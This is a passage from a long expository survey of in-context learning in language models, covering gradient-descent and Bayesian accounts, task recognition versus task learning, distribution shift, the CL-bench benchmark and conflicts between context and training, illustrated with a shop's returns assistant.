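Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) found in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* that the method a network used to fit a line to the examples in its input depended on the network's size. Gradient descent described one-layer networks best, though not very accurately. Networks with two to four layers behaved more like ridge regression, a version of least squares that prefers small coefficients, and networks with eight or more layers matched ordinary least squares. The researchers also trained a second network to recover the line's coefficients from the first network's activations. The coefficients became readable around the twelfth layer, a few layers after the sums of products needed to calculate them. The network therefore held the rule for the current task in its activations, where it lasted only as long as the input did.

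Akyürek and colleagues also tested the networks with too few examples to determine the answer. Their functions had eight coefficients, so with fewer than eight examples infinitely many linear functions fit perfectly, which is an instance of premise 1. The networks' predictions consistently matched the function whose coefficients were smallest overall. This preference was sensible because the researchers had drawn the coefficients from a bell curve centred on zero, but it came from training rather than from the context.

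### Do large language models do the same?

Dai and colleagues went further in 2023, arguing that large language models also learn from context by gradient descent, and that GPT models in effect fine-tune themselves as they process examples. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) objected in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that the evidence showed only that a transformer can simulate gradient descent, not that models trained on ordinary text do. The small networks had trained on sequences of examples from a single family of problems. The construction by von Oswald and colleagues also needs tables of weights in which more than 99.99% of the entries are zero, and the tables in LLaMA, Meta's family of language models, are far less sparse.

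Their other main argument is that the order of the examples affects the two kinds of learning differently. Plain gradient descent averages over all the examples, so their order doesn't change the result. Language models process text from left to right, and shuffling the examples often changes their answers. Shen and colleagues put eight examples in ten different orders and found that the 7-billion-weight LLaMA model varied much more in context than when they fine-tuned it on the same examples, even with versions of gradient descent that are sensitive to order. They also compared the ten most likely next tokens after each kind of learning. These tokens matched less closely between in-context learning and fine-tuning than between in-context runs with the examples in different orders.

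This is good evidence against the claim that in-context learning is gradient descent on the model's weights. It is weaker evidence against the idea that a large model contains a smaller, implicit model that it adjusts by something like gradient steps. Shen and colleagues tested a few likely locations for such a model but acknowledge that they could not search them all, and they call the equivalence an open hypothesis.

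Theorists have since extended the idea. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) applies it to classification, where the network sorts inputs into classes instead of predicting a number. *Learning without training* (2025) describes the effect of the context as an implicit update to the weights. Kaneko and Baldwin's *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026) considers a context that contains a model's earlier attempts and their scores, much as with the returns assistant and its rejected refunds. It shows that attention can favour the attempts that scored well, as a standard reinforcement learning algorithm does, though the match is exact only under simplifying conditions. These results don't establish how large commercial models work, but the case against premise 3 doesn't depend on the mechanism, because GPT-3's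 answers changed with its context.

### Averaging over possible tasks

Another account describes what in-context learning achieves, but not how the network does it. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) begins with the prompt "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". GPT-3's most likely next word is "Polish", although "a physicist" would also be true. Xie and colleagues suggest that models learn to do this by predicting ordinary documents. To continue a biography well, a model has to infer from the first few sentences that the text is a biography and what kind of fact should come next. The model uses the same ability to infer the task that the examples in a prompt have in common.

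In their account, the model's prediction is an average over all the tasks it might be facing, which they call concepts:

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept).

By Bayes' rule, the probability of a concept given the prompt is proportional to p(prompt | concept) × p(concept). The first factor measures how well the concept explains the prompt. The second is the prior, the concept's probability before the prompt.

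Suppose, to use invented numbers, that training has left the returns assistant with two possible rules, a 30-day limit with a prior of 99% and a 14-day limit with a prior of 1%. Staff occasionally make exceptions, so a refusal of a jacket between 15 and 30 days old has a probability of 10% under the first rule and 90% under the second. Each such refusal multiplies the odds of the 14-day rule by nine. After one refusal its probability is 8%, after two it is 45%, and after three it is 88%. The three acceptances make no difference, because both rules allow them. The assistant's probability of refusing the 20-day-old jacket is then

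0.88 × 0.9 + 0.12 × 0.1 ≈ 0.80.

Both the list of rules and the priors are in the weights. If the prior of the 14-day rule had been 1 in 10,000, the same three refusals would have raised its probability to only 7%, and the assistant would probably have issued the refund. If the rule had not been on the list, no number of refusals would have raised its probability above zero. So although this account refutes the strong form of premise 3, what the context can do still depends heavily on training.

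Xie and colleagues tested the idea on artificial text generated from five concepts, each with its own probabilities for what follows what. Transformers trained on a mixture of the five became more accurate when the prompt included more or longer examples. When the training text came from only one concept, extra examples did not help, presumably because there was nothing to infer. The model also failed on prompts from five new concepts. Their proof that the method eventually gives the best possible predictions likewise assumes that the concept behind the prompt was among those in training. Because the experiment was tiny, it shows that the concepts learned in training can set a hard limit on what a model infers from a prompt, but not how many concepts a model trained on much of the internet has learned.

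The researchers also trained LSTMs, an older type of network without attention. An LSTM processes a sequence one step at a time and carries an internal state forward. The LSTMs also learned in context, and did better than the transformers. This result fits Dreyfus's hopes for networks with an internal state.

### When training favours the context

In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) investigated whether a transformer ends up with a prior suited to a short list of tasks or one suited to a whole family of them. In one experiment, each training sequence recorded the colours of balls drawn from one of D urns. A network could memorise the urns and work out which one the balls came from. Or it could ignore the particular urns and estimate the mixture of colours from the balls in the sequence, which also works for urns that weren't in the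 training data.

The networks memorised the urns when there were few and came to use the general method when there were many. With intermediate numbers, they often learned the general method first and then lost it as training continued, because memorising gave slightly better predictions on the urns in the training data. The same pattern appeared in regression and classification. Wurgaft and colleagues explain it as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. A long list of urns is complicated to store, so a network memorises it only after enough training for the gain in accuracy to outweigh the added complexity. The training time this takes grows faster than the number of urns.

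Chan and colleagues study a related competition. In their model, one predictor uses only the query and has to rely on what it has memorised in the weights. The other uses only the labels in the context. A third component, α, decides how much to rely on each:

f = α × (in-weight prediction) + (1 − α) × (in-context prediction).

The in-weight predictor is poor on inputs that are rare in training, but it improves as it sees more examples of them. If there are two possible labels, its excess loss after N examples of the same input is roughly ln(N)/2N, or about 0.12 after 10 examples and 0.003 after 1,000. The in-context predictor is useful from the start, but irrelevant examples in the context limit its accuracy. Under the assumptions Chan and colleagues make, one irrelevant example among eight is enough to keep its loss above about 0.02 permanently. A network should therefore use the context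 for rare inputs and its weights for common ones, and with more training it can switch from context to weights for a given input. This mixture suits text, because a few words are very common and many are rare. Chan and colleagues also fine-tuned a real language model, Google's Gemini Nano 1, to memorise certain data, and found that this can weaken its ability to learn in context.

The clothes shop fine-tuned its assistant on two years of decisions made under a single limit, so the model could predict most of them from the date of purchase alone, and any instructions in the context contributed little. Such training encourages a model to answer from its weights. If the analysis is right, the shop would have done better to include decisions made under many different limits and state the relevant limit each time, because the model could then have predicted the decisions only by using the stated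 limit.

### The same examples in the context and in the weights

If the shop has 400 recent decisions under the new policy, it can either put them in the context window or fine-tune the model on them. *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Confavreux, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods on a simpler task. The researchers gave Llama3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, pairs of whole numbers below 100, with each pair labelled "Baz" or "Rud". A straight line through the grid of possible pairs separated the two labels, and the researchers varied its angle. They used up to 200 examples of each label, in the same order for both methods.

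In-context learning and fine-tuning were about equally accurate and learned at similar speeds, but they made different mistakes. In context, the model tended to behave as if the label depended on which of the two numbers was larger, which pulled its dividing line towards the diagonal. It also tended to give the same label to pairs that shared a number with an example. Fine-tuning produced a weaker pull towards the diagonal and more confident answers. It also changed the model's activations more drastically. By the middle layers, they had collapsed into two clusters, one for each label, while in-context learning preserved many of the differences between pairs. Confavreux and colleagues conclude that habits from pretraining affect in-context learning more than they affect fine-tuning. For the shop, examples in the context window are quick to replace, but they may do less to change an old assumption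 than fine-tuning on the same examples would.

When the two labels in the examples strictly alternated, the model gave the first label to every pair of numbers it was then asked to classify, even pairs that the context had explicitly given the other label. This was a complete failure at classification, but the model had followed a rule that fitted every example, since the labels alternated and the first label was due next. The examples alone could not show that the researchers meant the labels to depend on the numbers rather than on the order of the examples. More complicated patterns of labels had little or no effect.

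## Recognising a familiar task or learning a new one

A defender of the 1988 argument can give up the strong form of premise 3 and make the similar claim that the context only selects from a repertoire that training has fixed. The web is full of returns policies, many with 14-day limits, so the shop's new rule probably appeared many times in the returns assistant's training data. On this view, the assistant will still fail in a situation that needs something outside the repertoire.

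Researchers call this kind of selection "task recognition". The model uses the context to identify a task it already learned in training. In "task learning", the model uses the context to learn a mapping or rule that training did not supply. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, credit the term "task learning" to a 2023 paper by Jane Pan. Applying a 14-day limit requires only task recognition. The model would probably need task learning if the shop accepted returns only on orders whose numbers ended in 3 or 8, and the context showed this rule only through past decisions.

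### Changing the labels

Suppose the context contains film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", followed by an unlabelled review. The model could already judge film reviews before it saw the examples, so it could answer correctly either by recognising the task or by learning it from the examples. Researchers separate the two processes by changing the labels.

| Labels in the examples | Answer from recognition alone | Answer from learning the examples' mapping |
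| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | Correct label | Correct label |
| Random | Correct label | A guess |
| Flipped | Usual label | Opposite label |
| Arbitrary ("foo" and "bar") | A guess | Right one of "foo" and "bar" |

Early results favoured recognition. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) cites a 2022 finding by Min and colleagues that random labels barely lowered performance. *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), by a team mostly at Google, then showed that the result depended on model size. The team gave several families of models 16 examples of each label and flipped a growing share of the labels. Small models mostly kept giving the usual answers. Scored against the true labels, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was right 90.3% of the time when the examples were labelled correctly, but only 22.5% of the time when every label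 in them was flipped. There were only two labels, so it was following the flipped ones in about three-quarters of cases. The original GPT-3 models fell only to about 50%, as if the examples had weakened the old mapping without establishing the new one.

When the labels were "foo" and "bar", small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. On one test of whether a sentence follows from another, Google's PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion weights did no better than guessing, while the version with 540 billion did much better. Further training on instructions made PaLM better at learning arbitrary labels, but the resulting models never followed flipped labels more often than chance.

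All these models are now several generations old. The experiments still matter as history because they showed that how much a model relies on recognising a familiar task or learning a new one varies with its size and training.

Neither test is conclusive, though. "Give the opposite of the usual answer" is a simple task that a model could have learned in training. Arbitrary labels have a similar weakness, as Wang and colleagues point out. A model can judge the new review as it always has, find a similar review among the examples, and copy its label. To test this explanation, they trained small transformers to compute a linear function of some numbers and then look up the label for the result. After training on enough different labels, the networks could use labels they had never seen. But when the researchers replaced the linear function with a quadratic one, the networks failed to learn this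 new way of sorting inputs into categories, even though the right label was in the context.

### Evidence for recognition

Wies and colleagues proved that recognition alone can be very effective. Their theorem assumes that the training text is an unlabelled mixture of tasks, that the tasks are distinguishable, that each has at least some minimum probability in training, and that successive examples are roughly independent. Under these conditions, a well-trained model can come within any chosen margin ε of the lowest possible error, with probability at least 1 − δ, and the number of examples it needs grows only polynomially in 1/ε and 1/δ. The examples work by making the right task more probable, as in the Bayesian account of Xie and colleagues, whose proof needed an unlimited number of examples.

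The theorem explains how a few examples can help so much without any change to the weights. But it cannot show that models only recognise tasks, because it covers only tasks that were in the training mixture.

Models sometimes recognise specific items from their training data. In *Memorization in In-Context Learning*, Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the beginnings of items from public datasets and asked it to complete them. Without examples, it reproduced between 11% and 16.5% of the items exactly or nearly exactly, depending on the dataset. With 25 or 50 other items from the same dataset in the context, it reproduced between 18% and 63.5%. Where examples improved GPT-4's performance on the actual task, the improvement correlated closely with this recall. But Golchin and colleagues deliberately chose datasets that were in GPT-4's training data, so their results don't show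 how much examples help with new material.

In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) tested models on sequences of random tokens. A typical prompt contained a meaningless sequence such as "Category 40 ids node", another token, some unrelated tokens, and then the sequence again. The model had to predict the token that had followed the sequence the first time. Models from the Pythia family could do this, and they can hardly have memorised the sequences. But they did worse when the tokens were rare in ordinary text, which should make no difference to a purely abstract copying procedure. So the models had a general skill, but it worked best on tokens they had seen often in training.

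The limits of a repertoire are easier to see with numerical functions. Wang and colleagues trained separate small transformers on linear functions, quadratic functions and simple neural networks, then tested each on the other kinds. Given enough examples, each transformer behaved as if it were fitting the kind of function it had been trained on to the new data. For example, given 1 → 1, 2 → 4 and 3 → 9, a system limited to straight lines would use the best-fitting line, y = 4x − 10/3. For an input of 10, it would answer about 37, whereas the pattern of squares gives 100.

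The team also trained a network on all three kinds of function and tested it on four new kinds. On each, it did about as well as the best of the three networks trained on a single kind. They proved that, in a simplified mathematical model, the context shifts the prediction towards whichever training function has the lower error on the examples, and towards functions whose training inputs resembled the current ones.

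Their tests on Llama-3-8B gave similar results. When the examples paired each word with its opposite or its French translation, either one spelled backwards, the model tended to write the original word backwards instead. Simple reversal is probably more common in training text than translation followed by reversal. In another test, a random linear formula assigned each word one of ten labels, using the model's internal vectors for the words. Llama-3-8B got only about 10% right, no better than guessing, though it did much better on words that had already appeared with their labels. A small transformer trained specifically on the formula task could do it, so the task was learnable. But the test was very harsh, since a person who saw only the words would probably have been guessing too.

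### How varied training has to be

If training fixes which tasks a network can do, it matters whether those are only the tasks it was trained on or include others of the same general kind. Garg and colleagues tested networks on new linear functions from the same range as the ones in training. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) left part of the range out of training.

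Each of their tasks multiplied ten numbers by ten coefficients and added up the results. They fixed the overall size of the coefficients, so the tasks differed only in direction and corresponded to points on a sphere in ten dimensions. Tasks at nearby points give similar answers, and tasks at opposite points give the same answers with the signs reversed. They trained 12 networks, each only on tasks within a certain angle of one pole, with angles from 15° to 180°. On a globe, an angle of 90° from the North Pole covers the northern hemisphere, and 120° reaches as far south as Durban. They then tested every network on tasks from all over the sphere, with 50 examples in each context.

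Networks trained on less than about 120° did well inside their own region and worse outside it. Those trained on more did almost equally well everywhere, including close to the opposite pole. When the researchers added random noise to the answers, the threshold rose to about 135°. The number of layers did not affect the threshold. A wide region was not enough if it contained only a few distinct tasks.

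This is good evidence against the idea that networks only select from their training tasks. An ideal Bayesian predictor whose prior covered only the training region could at best select the closest task inside that region. The networks above the threshold did far better than that. The specialised networks had an advantage too, since they needed fewer examples than ordinary least squares within their own region.

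In ten dimensions, however, a 120° region covers about 94% of a sphere's surface, because most of the surface lies near the equator. The networks had to extrapolate only to the remaining 6%, although some of those tasks were up to 60° from any in training. In three dimensions, a 120° region covers only 75% of the sphere, yet Goddard and colleagues found roughly the same threshold. Extrapolation therefore seems to depend on how far a new task is from the trained ones, rather than on the share of all possible tasks that training covered.

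The new tasks were also all linear. Goddard and colleagues note that other researchers found failures with other changes, such as when every test task was at right angles to the training tasks. Goddard and colleagues' own results are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues, because a network with varied enough training can learn a straight line unlike any it has seen but may still fit a straight line to a curve. A defender of the repertoire can keep the claim by describing the repertoire as a set of families of tasks, but each family may contain infinitely many tasks that were not in training.

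### How error grows with distance

Theorists have tried to say how much worse a model can get as the tasks it meets move away from the tasks in its training. A simple bound uses the probability π(t) of each task t in training and its probability ρ(t) in use:

average error in use ≤ maxₜ [ρ(t)/π(t)] × average error on training tasks.

Developers use the same ratio to reweight training examples under covariate shift. Here it applies to whole tasks, and the bound depends on its largest value across tasks. If that value is 20, a model with an average error of 0.5% on its training tasks could have an error of up to 10% in use.

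The bound gives the worst-case error, which may be higher than the actual error. If a task never occurred in training, the ratio is infinite and the bound sets no limit on the error. All the tasks outside the training region in the experiment by Goddard and colleagues were of this kind, yet some of their networks handled them well. The bound depends only on how often each task occurred, so it doesn't account for similarities between tasks.

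Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, use the Wasserstein distance, which does take similarity into account. It is roughly the amount of probability that one would have to move, multiplied by how far, to turn one distribution into another. They show that, for a simplified transformer, a shift in the inputs widens the gap between the model and an ideal predictor by an amount proportional to this distance. This result applies when the questions change but the kinds of task stay the same, as when customers start asking about much older purchases under the same policies. They also find that uncertainty about which kind of task the context contains shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate, so the model should need only a few to recognise it.

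Developers can reduce the risk by choosing the training tasks differently. Azizian and Hasan (2025), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, conclude that giving unusual tasks more weight in training makes a model better at selecting the right task after a shift but worse at generalising, especially when data are scarce. *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025) gives a more encouraging result, proving that in-context learning can adapt optimally to a task's difficulty and remain robust under certain shifts.

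### De Wynter's tests

*Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025), which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, is one of the most thorough experimental studies of shifts in commercial language models. De Wynter tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE on nine tasks, collecting 1.89 million predictions from each. Eight tasks were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a string of digits contained an even number of zeros, whether one sequence was the reverse of another, and whether a list of moves led out of a maze. The ninth was to work out the balance left in a vending machine. He wrote most of the data in digits or arbitrary symbols so that the models would have to rely on the examples instead of their knowledge of language.

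De Wynter grants that in-context learning counts as learning under a standard definition from computer science, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. In his version, a learner has learned a task if, after seeing examples from one distribution, it has a high probability of keeping its error low on examples from any other. The definition doesn't restrict how the learner stores what it has learned, so it doesn't matter that a language model keeps the examples in its context window and doesn't change its weights. But a model satisfies the definition only if its error stays low when the distribution changes, which has to be tested by experiment.

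The models did get information from the examples. Accuracy rose as de Wynter increased their number, and average accuracy mostly peaked at 50 to 100 examples, far more than the handful people usually supply. When he replaced the instructions with random words, the best average accuracy on four of the nine tasks stayed within about three percentage points of its value with the best ordinary prompt, so the models must have been getting the task from the examples. But they may have recognised the task rather than learned it, because counting zeros and solving mazes are textbook problems that a model might identify even in unfamiliar symbols.

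For the shift tests, de Wynter changed the probabilities in the programs that generated the data. He set δ, the largest difference between the old and new probabilities, to 0, 0.2, 0.45, 0.65 and 0.85. The examples in the context still came from the original distribution. Average accuracy fell as δ increased with all the main prompting methods. The decline was steepest with chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model write out its reasoning in steps. Its fitted slope was −1.4, compared with −0.4 for examples without instructions. De Wynter concludes that the models pick up statistical regularities of the particular examples they see, including accidental ones, and that the more adaptable prompting methods make them depend more on those examples.

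Results also varied widely between similar tasks. The models averaged 94% at best at finding a fixed pattern in a string, but 63% at checking a route through a maze, although the same simple type of machine could do both. On the vending-machine sums they reached only 16%, and more examples hardly helped. De Wynter therefore calls in-context learning a real but weak form of learning.

De Wynter's evidence for fragility is weaker than his evidence for unevenness. The slopes suggest that accuracy fell by only a few percentage points on average over the whole range of shifts. Many of the shifted inputs were also much longer, with the average length in the reversal task rising from 86 characters to 567, so length rather than unfamiliarity may explain some of the decline. Conventional methods such as decision trees, which he trained on 2,000 examples, also got worse under the shifts on every task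 he tried them on except counting zeros, so a standard that disqualified in-context learning for this kind of fragility would also disqualify most machine learning.

### From those models to reasoning models

The four models date from 2023 and 2024, and de Wynter excluded reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. In most of his tests, a model could output no more than three tokens. His accuracy figures are therefore weak evidence about current models. A model that can write out its working can keep a running count of zeros or follow a route one move at a time, and a model with access to a computer can write a short program to do either.

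De Wynter's finding about chain-of-thought is harder to dismiss, because writing out steps made accuracy more sensitive to shifts. But his prompts imposed a fixed scheme of steps, whereas a reasoning model can propose a rule, check it against every example and try another if it fails. Given six staff decisions at the returns desk, it could test the length of ownership, then the price, then the last digit of the order number. He conjectures that reasoning models would do better on his tasks but still be fragile under shifts and uneven across tasks. CL-bench, a February 2026 benchmark by Tencent and Fudan University, tests newer models on knowledge that is new to them (see the next section).

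Reasoning also makes a fixed repertoire less restrictive. If a model knows only ten kinds of step but can combine any five in sequence, it has 100,000 procedures. Training need not have included each one, but the model still can't carry out a procedure that needs an eleventh kind of step.

### Do people have a repertoire?

Human learners also seem to build new behaviour out of old. De Wynter notes that B. F. Skinner's theory of learning makes it hard to explain how anyone could respond correctly to a new kind of problem without earlier reinforcement. The usual answer is that people combine behaviours they have already learned. De Wynter suggests that pretraining could play the same role for a language model as earlier experience does for a person. This is only an analogy between theories, but there is also a logical reason to expect learners to depend on what they bring to the examples. Given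 premise 1, a learner that favoured no rule over any other could never make a prediction from a set of examples. A person who sees the six staff decisions will think of the number of days long before the digits of the order number.

Dreyfus, who traced people's shared sense of similarity to their brains, bodies and needs, would have agreed. So a limited repertoire cannot by itself separate networks from people. The defender has to argue that a model's repertoire suits human situations less well than a person's, or that it is harder to extend. The first claim returns to premise 5, and researchers can test it one model and one kind of situation at a time. The second is somewhat persuasive even for a model that learns well in context. A clerk who works out the rule about order numbers on Monday can use it on Tuesday to make sense of the next odd rule, while a model with fixed weights has to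 start again unless something puts what it worked out on Monday back into its context window.

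## Using new information that contradicts training

If the shop writes its new 14-day limit into the returns assistant's instructions, the model doesn't have to infer anything. This is the easiest kind of change to handle, and a model that failed here would be unlikely to cope with changes it had to work out for itself. The model can still apply a rule badly if the rule is too unlike anything in training, or it may go back to the 30-day limit it learned from two years of decisions.

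### Invented laws and manuals

The largest test of unfamiliar information is CL-bench, by Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) of Fudan University and Tencent. It has 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks. One context describes the legal system of a fictional country, including its precedents, and the model has to decide cases under it. Others contain the rules of new games, the syntax of a new programming language, product manuals or experimental data. Experts spent about 20 hours on each context and its tasks. Inputs average about 10,400 tokens and contain all the new knowledge the model needs, so the model cannot fail because a search missed something.

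The experts invented some of the material. They also altered real material, for example by changing historical events or scientific definitions, and used documents too recent or obscure for a model to have learned much about them. To check that the model could not answer from training alone, Dou and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on 1,000 of the tasks without their contexts, and it solved 0.9%. With the contexts, it solved 23.7% of the full set.

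Nearly all of GPT-5.1's successes therefore depended on what was in the context window, so memorised answers cannot explain them, though skills the model already had still could. Dou and colleagues describe the knowledge in these tasks as new and the reasoning that uses it as something the model already has.

Still, 23.7% was the best result. The ten models in the test, all in their reasoning modes, averaged 17.2%.

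| What the context contains | Tasks | Solved by GPT-5.1 | Average of ten models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specialist knowledge, such as invented law or finance | 663 | 25% | 18% |
| Systems of rules, such as games or programming languages | 566 | 24% | 17% |
| Procedures, such as manuals and workflows | 471 | 24% | 19% |
| Data and simulated environments | 199 | 18% | 12% |

Dou and colleagues conclude from the last row that models find it harder to infer a law from data than to apply one that the context states, but their finer breakdown doesn't show that this is always true. On experimental data, GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 26.9%, both well above their overall scores. The low average comes from the other two kinds of task in that row. GPT-5.1 solved only 16.8% of the tasks on observational data, and most models scored below 11% on simulated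 environments, where the model often has to keep track of a complicated system as well as make inferences about it.

The form of the knowledge also made a large difference within a single subject. Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks that required finding and applying the right provision in a set of regulations, and GPT-5.1 solved more than 40%. The models did much worse at giving legal advice, which required weighing evidence and deciding whose interests were at stake. For Alibaba's Qwen 3 Max, the gap was more than 25 percentage points. Applying a returns policy is much more like applying regulations than giving legal advice.

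### Ignoring the context and misusing it

Dou and colleagues sorted the failures by type, and one answer could have several types of error. GPT-5.1 ignored something relevant in the context in 55.3% of its failed answers and used something from it incorrectly in 61.5%. About a third of its failed answers had the wrong format, and 1.4% were refusals.

The weaker models ignored the context in a larger share of their failures, up to 66%, while every model misused it in 60% to 66% of failures. Dou and colleagues take this to mean that stronger models are better at attending to the context but still struggle to apply it. The stronger models also failed less often, so shares of all tasks give a fairer comparison. GPT-5.1 ignored part of the context in about 42% of tasks and misused part of it in about 47%. For DeepSeek V3.2, the lowest-scoring model, the shares were about 57% and 52%. GPT-5.1 did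 better on both measures, though the difference in misuse was small.

One of the published failures involves a fictional drone company. The context was the documentation for its drone-control software, and the model had to turn an operator's requests into code using only the functions in that documentation. The operator wanted drone D-998 to make an urgent delivery of hazardous material to Sector 4 in gusting wind, and told the model to skip the safety checks with force_launch_override(), a function that did not exist. The model's instructions required it to refuse unsafe requests and offer a safe alternative.

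Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused to use the function and pointed out that the documentation didn't include it. But its alternative left out Safety_request_airspace(), which the documentation required, and never filled in the drone's number or the destination. The answer met two of the four marking criteria. This is a mixed result for Dreyfus and Dreyfus's argument. The model detected that the request did not fit the situation, an ability Dreyfus said networks lack, but then made mistakes that were closer to clerical errors.

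The example also shows that "context ignored" doesn't mean the model relied on its training instead. Gemini 3 Pro left out a step, and it had learned nothing in training about this company's airspace rules that it could have used in place of the context.

### What a score of 23.7% means

Each task has a list of yes-or-no criteria, which Dou and colleagues call rubrics, and a model solves the task only if its answer meets all of them. Tasks have 16.6 rubrics on average, covering facts, calculations, the order of steps, completeness and format.

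Suppose a model has the same chance p of meeting each rubric, and that meeting one has no bearing on whether it meets another. It then solves a task of average length with probability p¹⁶·⁶. To match GPT-5.1's score,

p¹⁶·⁶ = 0.237, so p ≈ 0.917.

On these assumptions, GPT-5.1 met about 92% of the rubrics, and a model with the average score of 17.2% met about 90%. It would be badly wrong to conclude from GPT-5.1's score of 23.7% that it misunderstood three-quarters of what it read.

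But the assumption of independence is doubtful, because one misunderstanding can make a model fail several rubrics at once. If the returns assistant misreads the purchase date, it will get the customer's eligibility, the refund and the wording of the reply wrong. Tasks also differ in difficulty, so a model may meet every rubric on an easy task and few on a hard one. And 51.1% of the tasks belong to sequences in which later tasks depend on the solutions to earlier ones. Passes and failures therefore cluster, and the more they cluster, the smaller the share of rubrics met for a given share of tasks solved.

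Results from May 2026 suggest that the clustering is strong. Wizwand's *Agentic Long-context Reasoning on CL-bench (test)* lists six systems, each combining the small model GPT-5-mini with different software for handling the context. The best system solved 26% of the tasks and met 63.4% of the rubrics. If the rubrics were independent, a system that met 63.4% of them would solve about one task of average length in 2,000. Some tasks have far fewer rubrics than average, which would raise that rate, but it would reach 26% only if tasks had about three rubrics each.

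If each task counts equally in the 63.4%, the answers that failed met about half of their rubrics on average:

(63.4 − 26) / (100 − 26) ≈ 0.51.

That system's typical failure was therefore not a near miss. All six solve rates are even numbers, as they would be with 50 tasks, so the sample may have been small. GPT-5-mini is also weaker than GPT-5.1. For both reasons, we can't tell from these figures how many rubrics GPT-5.1 met, but they make 92% look like an upper estimate.

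Some failures, though, are near misses. In one task, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 received data on an electron spiralling through a magnetic field and had to work out the angle at which the electron entered. It got the angle right but failed the task because it didn't justify its assumption about the field's direction or give the units of the position data. A physicist might mark that answer down a little, but the failure counts the same as leaving out the airspace request, which would make the drone company's delivery illegal.

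The grader was GPT-5.1 itself. Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen 3 Max agreed with its judgements more than 90% of the time, and people who checked 100 of its gradings found more than 90% of them accurate. That is good for an automatic grader, but a strict scoring rule magnifies small errors. If a grader wrongly failed one rubric in a hundred at random, a perfect set of answers would score about 85%.

Nobody has measured how well people do on CL-bench. Dou and colleagues explain that the experts who wrote the material would have an unfair advantage, and that people from outside the field might not know enough to start. For a fair comparison, they suggest giving newcomers to a subject as much time to study as they need. Without that comparison, we can't conclude from a model's low score that a careful human reader would have made fewer mistakes.

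### Newer models

All ten models are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of how the best models of late 2026 would do. Newer versions did not always score higher. GPT-5.2 solved 18.1% of the tasks, while its predecessor, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Some models did better with more time to reason. GPT-5.1 rose from 21.2% at its lowest reasoning setting to 23.7% at its highest, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 gained 5.7 points.

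For recent models, HANDBOOK.md gives a better idea of how a returns assistant might perform. This benchmark, by the data company Surge AI, tests whether a model can follow company policy over long contexts while using a firm's internal tools. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 52.3%, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 47.7% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 47.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 36.6%. These scores can't be compared with those from CL-bench, because the tasks are different and the models have to act as well as answer. But even with the policy in their context, the best models were still not reliable.

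Both benchmarks supply the rules in an orderly form, but a real shop may not. A manager might announce the new limit in a staff chat, correct it an hour later and mention an exception the following week. Epoch AI's *CL-bench Life* describes a companion test by the same team as the original. Its 405 tasks use similarly disorderly material, drawn from everyday conversations, scattered notes and records of what people did.

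### When the context and the weights disagree

A knowledge conflict is a disagreement between what a model learned in training and what its context window contains. The shop's new limit creates one, because the fine-tuned assistant has learned another number. Information can also be unfamiliar without causing a conflict, such as the precedents of a newly invented country, which the model learned nothing about in training.

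Some contexts in CL-bench contradict training because experts created them by altering real facts and definitions. But Dou and colleagues break down scores by type of knowledge, not by whether it contradicts training, so the scores don't show how often models answered from training instead of the context.

Other experiments show that neither the context nor the training always prevails. Large models followed flipped labels more often than small ones did, and Confavreux and colleagues found that habits from pretraining distorted what Llama3-8B learned from examples. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (Goworek and Dubossarsky, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by Xu and colleagues, which reports that models may rely on the context more or less depending on whether it agrees with what they have stored. It also cites a 2026 study by Camassa and Shiller of a different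 conflict, between an instruction and a series of examples that break it. After enough contrary examples, models can stop following the instruction and continue the pattern. How easily a model switches is hard to predict from its scores on standard tests of ability.

This matters to the clothes shop, whose assistant may have both the new instruction and a record of old conversations in its context window. Twenty polite acceptances of 25-day-old jackets in that record would be examples that contradict the instruction.

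### Redefining a word

Goworek and Dubossarsky studied a very small version of the problem in October 2026. They told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model with about 14 billion weights, to interpret one common word as if it were another, and then had it complete a sentence. They used 30 words, which gave 30 × 29 = 870 pairs, counting each direction separately.

As an illustration, the natural word to complete "The cat chased the tiny gray ___" is "mouse", and the instruction could be to interpret "letter" as "mouse". Averaged over all the word pairs, the model gave the natural word a probability of 18% without any redefinition, and the substitute almost none. After the instruction, the probability of the substitute rose to 59% and that of the natural word fell to 2%. One sentence of instruction was therefore enough to override an association that the model must have learned from an enormous amount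 of text.

The researchers then inserted another sentence between the instruction and the gap. This sentence either used a word normally, as in "The mouse eats crumbs", or put the wrong word in its place, as in "The letter eats crumbs". They did not tell the model that this sentence was related to the instruction. The inserted sentence made very little difference when there was no instruction before it.

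| Instruction | Sentence that follows | Effect on the instruction |
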